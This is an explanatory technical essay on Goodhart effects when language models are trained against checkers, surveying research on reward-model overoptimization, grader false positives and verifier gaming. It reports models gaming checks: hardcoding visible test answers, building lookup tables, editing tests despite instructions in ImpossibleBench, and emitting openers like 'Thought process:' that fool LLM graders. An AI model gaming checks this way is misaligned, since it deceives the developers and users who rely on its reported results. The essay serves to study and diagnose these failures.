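Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

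With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under best-of-n sampling followed

true score = d(A − Bd)

where A and B depend on the proxy. They chose this form after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested it at up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The curve predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a fit made after the fact.

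The true score peaks at d = A/(2B), where its slope, A − 2Bd, is zero. With the illustrative values A = 1 and B = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats. The table compares this curve with the straight line for B = 0.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Score if B were 0 | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
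| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

All the gains would be gone at d = 5, but best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples to get there. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d(A − B log d), which bends more slowly per unit of d. But reinforcement learning can reach much larger values of d, and the gold score fell there too.

The proxy score rises roughly in a straight line with d, and Gao and colleagues interpret the amount by which A falls below that line's slope as the regressional effect. They attribute the B term mostly to extremal effects, because the policy's answers drift away from the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller B, which fits this interpretation if they generalized better to unfamiliar answers. But no experiment separated the two effects, so the attribution rests on interpreting the curve.

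They also worked out what would happen if a developer periodically retrained the proxy on fresh comparisons. Split a reinforcement learning run of total distance d into k rounds of distance d/k, and assume that A and B stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round contributes (d/k)(A − B log(d/k)), so the total is

d(A − B log d + B log k)

Retraining adds B·d·log k but does not change the A term, so it helps only with the extremal effect. This makes sense because a new proxy is trained on the policy's current answers but still has noise of its own. The result is derived from the fitted curve, and Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment. The formula must fail for large k, because it predicts unlimited gains as retraining becomes more frequent.

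A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position. Unexpectedly, its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence that a more capable policy doesn't exploit a reward model faster.

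### Graders and stronger generators

More recent work on graders suggests that the policy's ability does matter. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 language models both to write and to grade solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The graders had no reference answers and reasoned about each solution in writing before declaring it correct or incorrect.

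Graders caught a smaller share of wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate (the share of wrong solutions it accepted) was 32% for solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Graders were only slightly better at recognizing correct solutions when the model that wrote them was stronger.

Suppose the grader accepts 95% of correct solutions from either model. If the weaker model is right half the time, a pass raises the chance that its solution is correct from 50% to 75%. If the stronger model is right 80% of the time, a pass raises that chance only from 80% to 82%. The grader's Youden index J falls from 0.63 for the weaker model to 0.12 for the stronger one, and training would be correspondingly slower.

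Zhou and colleagues explain the decline by the kinds of errors models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a grader can spot without solving the problem. Strong models tend to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. An automated count confirmed that surface-level errors become rarer as models improve. If graders partly rely on coherence as a sign of correctness, the decline is a case of model insufficiency, because coherence separates right answers from wrong ones much better for weak models than for strong ones. A better grader didn't solve the problem, since GPT-4o improved the results on strong models' solutions little more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did.

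These comparisons are between different fixed models, though, and a policy may change differently during training. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how far audits done before training understate the errors that matter during it. They treat growing error as a hypothesis for checkers that have a reference answer. Zhang's leaky tests are evidence against it, since the false positives did not grow over 800 steps. As evidence that error can grow, Gupta and Joshi cite a model that scored individual reasoning steps and became less accurate as training went on without updating it. They also cite a study in which a weak judge marked medical answers against a rubric. Among the criteria for which the policy newly gained credit, the share it did not deserve grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

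### Long programs and tests of single features

A similar problem arises when test suites are used to check large programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser with a reference implementation of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agents received a specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. A hidden suite tested the same features together in realistic use. For a database, the visible tests separately covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test might need all three in one query. The specification required such combinations, and the reference implementations passed both suites.

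This study did not train a model. The agents wrote code, ran the visible tests and revised, while an outer search loop chose which version to develop further. Almost all visible scores were close to the maximum by the end, but hidden scores were often far lower. Zhao and colleagues report that, at the 90th percentile of runs, the gap between the two grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference implementation (the body of the paper gives 27). This describes the bad cases, and size predicts the gap only loosely, with an R² of 0.21. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

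The most common failure was "feature isolation". In one database, the agent had written a separate handler for each type of clause, with no shared record of tables, columns and aliases. Each handler worked alone, and the program passed every visible test, but it passed only 35% of the hidden ones because the grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. A programmer building a database would probably start from a shared representation, so passing single-feature tests would be good evidence that the whole program worked. Passing them is much weaker evidence when the program was built to satisfy them one at a time.

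That reading makes SpecBench an example of an extremal effect, but some of the trend may have a simpler cause. The shortest tasks averaged 53 visible tests for about 5,100 lines of reference code, and the longest averaged 54 for about 45,600, so the number of tests per thousand lines fell from about ten to about one. The number of possible feature combinations also grows much faster than the number of features: 10 features form 45 pairs, and 50 features form 1,225. Larger programs would therefore have larger gaps in their tests even if agents wrote all programs in the same style, and the tests would miss more ordinary mistakes, which is a regressional effect.

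The trend during the search is more informative, because the tests stay the same while the pressure increases. The gap did not close with more steps, and for two of the three search methods the typical gap widened late in the search. The third method, which always kept the best-scoring version so far, had a flatter curve. This is moderate support for an extremal effect. Giving the agents visible tests of feature combinations reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but increased it by 25 points on a C compiler.

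The compiler task also produced the most blatant failure, in which one agent generated a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test program to its stored output. The table scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. It replaced an earlier version from the same search, a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. This is an adversarial effect, like the stored-answer median program. Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare.

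Stronger models had smaller gaps on SpecBench. This is consistent with the results on graders, because a stronger model can make fewer errors while the errors it does make are harder to catch. The SpecBench gap also depends on how much of a program is wrong, and stronger models get more right, whereas the graders' false-positive rate is calculated only from wrong solutions.

### Stopping early

If harm comes from moving too far from familiar solutions, a developer could stop training sooner. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop and tests it in small environments such as grid worlds.

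A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. The policies that the environment allows then form a solid with flat faces, and any reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too, as long as the policy is inside the solid. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along it, and moving in the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward. The speed bonus on the median task works much like this, with the time needed to read the list as the face.

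The proxy also climbs less steeply after each face, and this gives the stopping rule. If the developer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, training should stop once the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum possible rate. This threshold is half the maximum rate for an angle of 30 degrees and about a sixth for 10 degrees. Up to that point, no true reward within θ of the proxy can have fallen.

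An exact calculation was infeasible even in these small environments, so they approximated the path that training takes. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, and the rule prevented the fall every time. But because the rule guards against the worst possible true reward, it usually stopped training while the actual one was still rising, and the average loss ranged from 10% to 44% of the reward depending on the environment. Someone training a language model also can't compute the solid and usually has no bound on the angle. The practical substitute is to run a held-out check at regular intervals and stop training when its results level off while the reward keeps climbing.

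In the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It made the policy stop moving sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

### When a KL penalty fails

The protection from a KL penalty depends on how large the checker's errors can get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a reward that is the sum of true quality and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy, while its true quality is no better.

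A policy can raise its average reward by behaving like the base policy nearly all the time and very occasionally producing a solution with an enormous error. To raise the average by about 10, it can produce solutions with a reward above 1,000 one time in a hundred, or above a million one time in 100,000. The table gives the KL divergence from the base policy when the base policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and with probability e⁻ᵗ, which is not.

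| Reward of the rare solutions | New frequency | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

A policy can raise its average score by producing solutions with extreme checker errors slightly more often. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the KL penalty for a given gain in score shrinks towards zero as the errors get more extreme. If the errors have an exponential tail, such solutions are so rare under the base policy that the penalty never becomes small. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without bound.

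They tested two open reward models for heavy tails, and the scores mostly appeared light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high rewards. Producing the best text they found one time in a hundred would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

Light-tailed independent errors should not have produced the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the decline probably occurred because error and quality were not independent. In one of their examples, the proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but only middling solutions have any error. Strong selection then mostly finds middling solutions with large errors, since excellent solutions with equally high scores are much rarer. They also allow that the reward models in the 2022 experiments may have had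 heavier tails.

### Rewards that stop at 1

A pass/fail reward prevents a policy from substantially raising its average reward through very rare outputs with extreme scores, as Kwa and colleagues note for bounded rewards in general. A solution can add no more to the average than its own frequency. To gain 10 percentage points of pass rate from a false positive, the policy has to produce it at least 10% of the time, so a reviewer who reads 100 random outputs will almost certainly come across it. The same review would probably miss a heavy-tailed exploit that appears once in 100,000 outputs.

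The bound doesn't make the passing solutions correct, though. As in Mroueh's idealized result, the ideal policy under a KL penalty has the same share of wrong solutions among its passes as the base policy. This protects well if the base policy's passes are mostly correct, as in the median task before the speed bonus. On a hard task, the base policy might write a correct program once in a million attempts and a passing shortcut once in a thousand. The ideal policy then produces a thousand shortcuts for every correct program, however strong the penalty. Staying close to the base policy prevents an extremal effect in this setting but leaves the regressional effect in place.

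The cap also has to apply to each solution's reward. Kwa and colleagues show that capping only the average reward makes matters worse, because a policy can reach the cap through a rare exploit with almost no KL divergence, and the penalty then pulls the rest of its behavior back to the base policy. A developer can also lose the protection by accident, for example by rewarding a program for its speed relative to a reference program. A program that skips the work may then score in the thousands.

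GRPO limits the damage from such an outlier, since no advantage in a group of eight can exceed +2.65. But the outlier also stretches the standard deviation so much that an honest correct program and one that crashes both get about −0.38. Clipping the reward would restore the difference between them, but it can also remove information the designer wanted. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that, with clipped profits, gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

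## Causal effects: rewarding signs of quality that do not produce it

A causal Goodhart effect occurs when a proxy and a goal are correlated and someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, careful programmers tend to write code that is both documented and correct, so a developer might reward documentation in the hope of getting correct programs. But a docstring, the short description at the top of a Python function, doesn't change what the function returns.

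This can happen even when the regulator misunderstands nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Building enough windmills in one area will change the wind, so acting on the model makes it inaccurate.

### Three ways to act on a proxy

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three forms of the effect, which differ in where the regulator intervenes.

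One option is to act on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. For example, programmers who take more care write both better documentation and more correct code, and a software company might encourage care by giving them more time. But once everyone is careful, documentation no longer distinguishes good code from bad, because the remaining differences come from other causes. The outcome can still be better than before, and harm comes only if the company keeps optimizing documentation after it has stopped indicating good code.

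A model can also raise the proxy without achieving the goal by acting on an intermediate step between them. For example, a checker might count the errors in a program's log, because correct programs raise fewer exceptions and so log fewer errors. A program that catches every exception and returns 0 instead has a clean log whether or not it works.

The regulator can also set the proxy directly. Many linters let a programmer switch off a warning by adding a comment to the line, which lowers the number of warnings without fixing the code. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. They count the example as causal only if the teacher is the regulator, and as adversarial if the teacher is an agent with separate goals.

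In checker-based training, the policy, not the developer, writes the exception handler or the comment. When the policy happens to write one, the checker rewards that output, and the update makes the policy more likely to write another.

### Selecting documented code and training for documentation

Suppose half of a group of programmers are careful. They document 90% of their programs, and 80% of their programs are correct. The other half document 30%, and 40% of their programs are correct. Within each half, documentation and correctness are unrelated. If each half writes 500 programs, the totals are:

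| | Documented | Correct among these | Undocumented | Correct among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 450 | 360 | 50 | 40 |
| Not careful | 150 | 60 | 350 | 140 |
| All | 600 | 420 (70%) | 400 | 180 (45%) |

Overall, 60% of the programs are correct. A developer who chooses only documented programs gets 70%, so documentation is useful for selection.

Now the developer pays a bonus for documentation instead, and everyone documents everything. The careless programmers add docstrings to the same code as before, so the documentation rate rises from 60% to 100% while correctness stays at 60%. Documentation also no longer helps the developer choose correct programs, since only 60% of documented programs are now correct. If the bonus had made everyone careful, correctness would have risen to 80%, but programmers earn the same bonus for just adding docstrings.

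Under Mroueh's idealized training, the policy would end up producing only the documented part of its original output, which is 70% correct, just as under selection. A real network can instead learn to attach a docstring to any program, which leaves correctness at 60%. This separate habit is probably easier to learn, because a docstring looks much the same on every task, while the care needed to write a correct program takes a different form on each one. Correctness could even fall below 60% if the new habit interferes with writing the code.

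Gao and colleagues argue that causal effects behave like regressional ones. This is true under selection, where documentation is a noisy measure of correctness, and choosing by it gains 10 points where a perfect checker would gain 40. Training can make the two effects differ because it may change the correlation between the proxy and quality. In the regressional model, which has normally distributed noise, a higher proxy value always means higher expected quality, but in the documentation example, the proxy reaches its maximum and the expected gain disappears.

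### Linters as rewards

The polished median program is a small case of the same thing. One version looks like this:

```python
def median(values: list[float]) -> float:
    """Return the median of a non-empty list of numbers."""
    middle_index = len(values) // 2
    return values[middle_index]
```

The program never sorts the list. Given [3, 1, 2], it returns 1, and the median is 2. A linter has nothing to report.

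Suppose a policy writes eight median functions, of which four are correct and four are wrong because they don't sort the input. Three of the correct functions and one of the wrong ones have annotations and a docstring. Only these four pass the linter, and 75% of them are correct, so selecting by the linter beats choosing at random. With a reward for zero warnings, GRPO gives an advantage of +1 to each function that passes, including the wrong one, and −1 to each function that fails, including the correct one. If the policy learns to add annotations and docstrings to everything it writes and changes nothing else, all eight functions pass and four are correct. The group then gives no further gradient, and the wrong functions still don't sort the input.

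In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this example. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with rewards from static analysis, the kind of inspection a linter performs. For one set of tasks, a program earned the reward if the type checker MyPy found no problems such as missing annotations or mismatched types. They also ran unit tests on 519 separate tasks, and these tests served as a held-out check in the runs that rewarded only the analysis.

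Training on the analysis alone raised the share of clean programs from 14–22% to between 94% and nearly 100%. The table shows the effect on correctness, measured by the unit tests. The middle column, calculated from the published pass rates, is the share of programs that passed both checks divided by the share that passed the analysis.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct before training | Correct among clean programs before training | Correct after training for clean code |
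|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.7% | 23.0% | 4.4% |
| 3 billion | 49.9% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| 7 billion | 59.0% | 68.3% | 56.5% |

Before training, clean programs were correct more often than the average program. After training, nearly all programs were clean, but fewer were correct than at the start. The results for the two larger models resemble the documentation example, except that correctness also fell slightly. However, the middle column is based on only 73 to 113 programs per model. Task difficulty, rather than care, is probably the shared cause of part of the correlation, since a model is more likely to write code that is both clean and correct when the task is easy.

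Yao and colleagues used two other sets of tasks to study security flaws, including SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. On these tasks, even before training, programs that passed the analysis were hardly more likely to be correct than those that failed. Training on the analysis alone lowered the unit-test pass rate in five of six cases. In the worst case, with the 3-billion-parameter model, it fell from 28% to 16%. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on unit tests alone for the injection tasks raised its correctness from 65% to 87% but lowered the share of programs without a detected flaw from 88% to 6%.

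The analysis can still be useful, since a developer may want secure, well-typed code for its own sake, and the share of programs that were both clean and correct rose in eight of the nine cases. The reward improved what it measured and failed only as a proxy for correctness. Compared with training on unit tests alone, adding the reward to the tests gave far cleaner code, but correctness was lower in seven of nine cases, the same in one and higher in one. All of these are single results from one model family on fairly short programs. The pass rates also don't separate programs that fixed a type error from any that silenced the warning with a comment.

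In early experiments on another dataset, Yao and colleagues saw a more extreme result. When trained for code quality alone, the model produced empty programs or programs containing only comments, which have no vulnerabilities or type errors.

### Coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that its tests execute, and a developer could use it to reward a model for writing good tests. The three original tests execute every line of the odd-only median program, so coverage is 100%, but none of them reveals that the program lacks a branch for even-length lists. Coverage counts only lines that exist, so a missing branch doesn't lower it. A test can also run the whole program without checking the result. It gets the same coverage as a test that does check, but it catches only crashes.

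Coverage does have some causal role, because a test can't catch a fault in a line that it never runs. But coverage and fault detection also share a cause, the size of the test suite, since more tests usually cover more lines and catch more faults. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and measured how many artificially inserted faults each suite caught. Once they controlled for the number of tests, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness was only low to moderate. They trained no model on coverage, so their result bears on how much can be gained by selecting test suites for coverage. A policy rewarded for coverage could do worse than that by writing tests that run code without comparing its results to expected values.

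### Surface features that sway graders

Graders reward many features that usually accompany good answers, such as a confident tone or a structured layout. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit a likely weakness. On average, each model preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. But against an alteration called "hedge stripping", one model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time. Larger models were not always more robust, as one with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of alteration.

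These pairs are fixed, and a policy in training can go much further. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found an example when one of their training runs collapsed. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and replied yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence rose sharply. It had learned to write only the opening of a solution, such as "Thought process:", and the grader kept accepting it. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of the outputs became this one phrase.

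Zhao and colleagues then gave empty responses of this kind to a range of graders from 2024 and 2025. The table shows how often five of these graders accepted four such responses on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

| Grader | A blank space | A colon | "Thought process:" | "Solution" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.4% | 91.7% | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.0% | 86.6% | 87.8% | 88.6% |
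| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.7% | 53.6% | 23.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | 10.0% | 22.3% | 35.9% |
| o1 | 8.5% | 6.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% |

The causal explanation is that a phrase like "Thought process:" normally comes before a worked solution, so a grader may treat it as evidence of one. The policy then writes the phrase and leaves out the solution. This fits the openers fairly well, but it doesn't explain why a grader would accept a blank space. The grader might instead be solving the problem itself and comparing its own answer with the reference. That would fit what Zhao and colleagues also found: removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate for such responses on MATH from 78.7% to 2.8%. A blank response is also unlike what a grader normally sees, so the collapse is at least partly an extremal effect.

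#### The rephrasing test

A more direct way to look for a causal effect is to change the suspected feature, hold everything else constant, and see whether the reward changes. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Under Attack* for process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of just the final answer. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems, with reward only from the Skywork process reward model. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy on the same problems never got above 3–4%.

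Then they had solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased with the mathematics unchanged. Before rephrasing, the average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy's solutions and 0.641 for the trained policy's. Rephrasing lowered the trained policy's reward to 0.472, which removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

The other 57% of the gain survived rephrasing, but it is not evidence of better reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to zero during training, so most of this gain must come from some other feature that the reward model scores highly and that doesn't produce right answers. The 43% is also approximate. Tiwari and colleagues compared the rephrased solutions with the untrained policy's original wording, so the figure includes any drop in reward that rephrasing would cause in an ordinary solution.

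That loss is probably small. When they rephrased ordinary solutions for a larger version of Skywork, the reward changed by only −0.02 on average. A developer who ran this test before training would have concluded that style hardly mattered. But the test covered only wording that people and models normally use, and training had produced wording that the reward model scored much higher.

A second process reward model, from the Qwen family, failed in a different way. It looks for the first wrong step, and Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward for the whole solution. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step.", which has no mathematical errors because it does no mathematics. Yao and colleagues' empty programs are the same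 kind of failure. In both cases the checker penalized faults. Good work usually has few faults, but a policy can avoid them most easily by doing no work.

### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

Causal effects can occur even when the checker follows fixed logical rules and so lacks a language model's bias toward certain phrases. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found one such effect in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Their tasks describe a set of trains, the cars each train pulls, and the properties of those cars. Some trains are eastbound and the others westbound, and the model has to write a rule that explains which are which. In a tiny example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west, so a good answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car.

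Many different formulas can express the same rule, so the checker doesn't compare the answer with a reference solution. It applies the answer to the given trains and tests whether every label is correct. A model can therefore pass by writing "train0 is eastbound", which labels both trains correctly but is useless for any other train. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the model acts on an intermediate step. A good rule produces correct labels, which produce a pass, but the model has supplied the labels without the rule.

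#### Equivalent problems with new names

Helff and colleagues exposed these answers by renaming the trains and cars. Train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, but the first train still has a red car and goes east. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train0 fails because no train has that name any more. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed on the original problem and failed on the renamed one. The method needs only the model's output, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are hidden.

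They tested each model on 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty. The table gives some results for the hardest 250 tasks. The last column is calculated from the other two, on the assumption that every answer that survived the renaming is right.

| Model | Solved after renaming | Shortcuts | Wrong share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | about 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 35% |
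| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 96% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 58% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0% |

Judged by the original checker alone, GPT-5 nano would appear to solve 77% of the hardest tasks, well ahead of GPT-5. Across all models, Helff and colleagues counted only 40 shortcuts on the easier half of the difficulty levels, compared with 458 on the harder half. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini produced more real solutions but also more shortcuts.

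Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, since no other model they tested produced any. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo models that did have this training took no shortcuts either. The comparison between the two 32-billion-parameter Olmo models is more useful. Olmo 3.1 was trained for longer than Olmo 3 in the same way, and it produced 13 shortcuts across all tasks, while Olmo 3 produced none. GPT-4o's results also matter because they show that a model can fail nearly every hard task without resorting to lists.

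#### Two training runs with different checkers

To test whether the checker causes the behaviour, Helff and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo model twice for about 500 steps. The reward came from the original checker in one run and from the renamed problems in the other. They tracked both scores, each out of 10, in both runs.

With the original checker, the scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept climbing while the score on renamed problems levelled off, and the gap was about 3.5 points by the end. When the reward came from the renamed problems, the gap stayed near zero throughout. Since the runs differed only in the checker, this is good evidence that training with the original checker led the model to list labels. However, there was only one run per checker, with one fairly small model and one kind of puzzle.

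Zhang saw no such growth with leaky unit tests, probably because the mistakes those tests let through were specific to each task. Like the docstring, a list of labels works on every task in the benchmark, so the model can learn it once and reuse it.

Renaming doesn't catch every wrong answer. A model could list the properties of each eastbound train, for example "a red car and three wheels, or a blue car and a long roof", and this list would survive the renaming because it mentions no names. A simple rule that fits the given trains by coincidence would also survive. The gap near zero in the second run shows that the model didn't learn to list names, but it doesn't show how many of the model's rules would hold for new trains.

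Some of the shortcuts looked more like rules than others. GPT-5 mini sometimes just listed the eastbound trains. In one case GPT-5 wrote a formula under which a train is eastbound if it has one of several named cars, which is really a list written as a rule. Helff and colleagues suggest that optimization may be pushing models to conceal what they are doing. But the task asked for a rule, and a model that couldn't find one might write its list as a rule without trying to hide it. Helff and colleagues could not see GPT-5's reasoning, and the formula alone fits either explanation.

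## Adversarial effects: solutions aimed at the checker

The stored-answer median program looks for the three lists used in the test suite, which matter only because the checker uses them. This is an adversarial effect, in which an agent whose aims differ from the designer's targets a proxy because the designer uses it as one.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that such an agent can produce a regressional, extremal or causal effect, for example by setting the metric directly. It therefore doesn't need a new statistical mechanism. The effect is adversarial because the agent applies the optimization pressure.

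### Independent aims and the cobra effect

In adversarial misalignment, one of two families of adversarial effect that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, the agent already has its own goal and exploits the selection it knows the regulator will apply. Suppose a coding model favours a particular software library and can predict which of its programs will pass the tests. It writes 100 programs, of which 50 pass, and uses the library in exactly those 50. Someone who read all 100 would find the library in half of them, which would look like random choice. But the developer keeps only the programs that pass, and all of those use the library. If the test results also serve as rewards, training makes the library even more common.

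The other family takes its name from a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India. British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The breeders had no reason to want dead cobras until the authorities paid for them. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's metric

In a normal cobra effect, the agent changes something that affects the metric but that the regulator had overlooked or treated as fixed. With a checker, this could be the test file, if the developer assumes that the model will change only the program.

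A model trained on a checker fits the cobra story better, because the base policy has no goal involving three lists of numbers until a reward depends on them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from scheming on similar grounds. A scheming model pursues an objective that conflicts with its designer's, but for reward hacking "no hidden agenda is required".

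The comparison is limited because the breeders knew about the reward and wanted it, whereas a gradient step makes rewarded outputs more probable without necessarily making the model want reward. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition is also very broad. It includes "non-causal" cobra effects, in which an agent with an incentive selects harder on the metric and so worsens a regressional or extremal effect. If every policy trained on a checker counts as such an agent, the sampling program that won the speed bonus is adversarial too, and the category covers almost everything that training does. To be useful, the category has to be limited to solutions aimed at the checker.

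### What "deliberate" requires

Three kinds of evidence might show that a model exploited a checker deliberately:

- The solution makes sense only given the checker.
- The behaviour disappears when the checker changes.
- The model's reasoning mentions the checker.

Only the checker explains why the stored-answer program was written as it was, because no method for finding medians would treat [3, 1, 2] as a special case. The odd-only program also passes, but an ordinary mistake can explain it.

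Khalifa and colleagues found real counterparts of both programs. For a function called `sum_squares`, one model wrote code that compared the input with the two lists in the visible tests, returned the expected 6 or 14 for those, and returned 0 for everything else. On another task, the same model wrote a reasonable sorting algorithm that passed the visible tests but left out a boundary condition. Khalifa and colleagues count only `sum_squares` as reward hacking. In a third, less obvious case, a model was asked for a function that finds the largest number below n that divides n. Its function always returned 1, which is right for the primes 3 and 7 in the visible tests. A careless programmer might have done the same, but the model's code included a comment that it was overriding the implementation "to make the test pass".

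A change of checker is harder to interpret, because any rewarded habit may fade if the developer stops rewarding it and continues training. This would apply to docstrings and label lists as well as to stored answers. Changing the tests and observing the same model without further training is more informative. A model that has been copying the tests will store new answers if it can see the new tests, and will have nothing to copy if it can't, so the behaviour may change form instead of disappearing.

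Suppose three models write the same stored-answer program. The first writes in its reasoning that the task is too hard and that it will match the tests instead. The second writes no reasoning. Early in training, it sometimes copied test values into its code, and because those programs passed, thousands of updates turned the copying into a habit. The third has trained on the median task so often that it has memorized the whole program.

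| Model | Program makes sense without the checker? | Output when the prompt shows new tests | Reasoning mentions the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons about the tests | No | New stored answers | Yes |
| Copies tests by habit | No | New stored answers | No |
| Memorized the program | No | Old stored answers, which now fail | No |
| Writes the odd-only program | Yes | Odd-only program | No |

On the original task, the three stored-answer programs earn the same reward and are wrong on the same inputs. On other tasks, the model that reasons about tests and the one that copies them by habit can both exploit any visible test suite, but the memorized program does not pass new tests.

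It therefore seems reasonable to call an effect adversarial if the solution makes sense only as a way to pass the checker. Calling the behaviour deliberate is a stronger claim, which requires at least that it adapt to the checker. Reasoning about the tests supports that claim, but the model that copies by habit does the same damage without such reasoning.

### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks that a correct program should be unable to pass. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, and SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, and altered the tests to contradict the task descriptions. A "one-off" alteration changes a single expected value, so a test of a median function might require 3 for [3, 1, 2] instead of 2. A "conflicting" alteration adds a test that contradicts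 an existing one, so the same list must give both 2 and 3. Models were instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if the tests looked wrong.

GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Zhong and colleagues found four types of exploit: editing the tests, writing special cases for them, changing how values compare with each other, and recording earlier calls so that the same input could give different results. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used all four types regularly, whereas more than 79% of the exploits by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder involved editing the tests.

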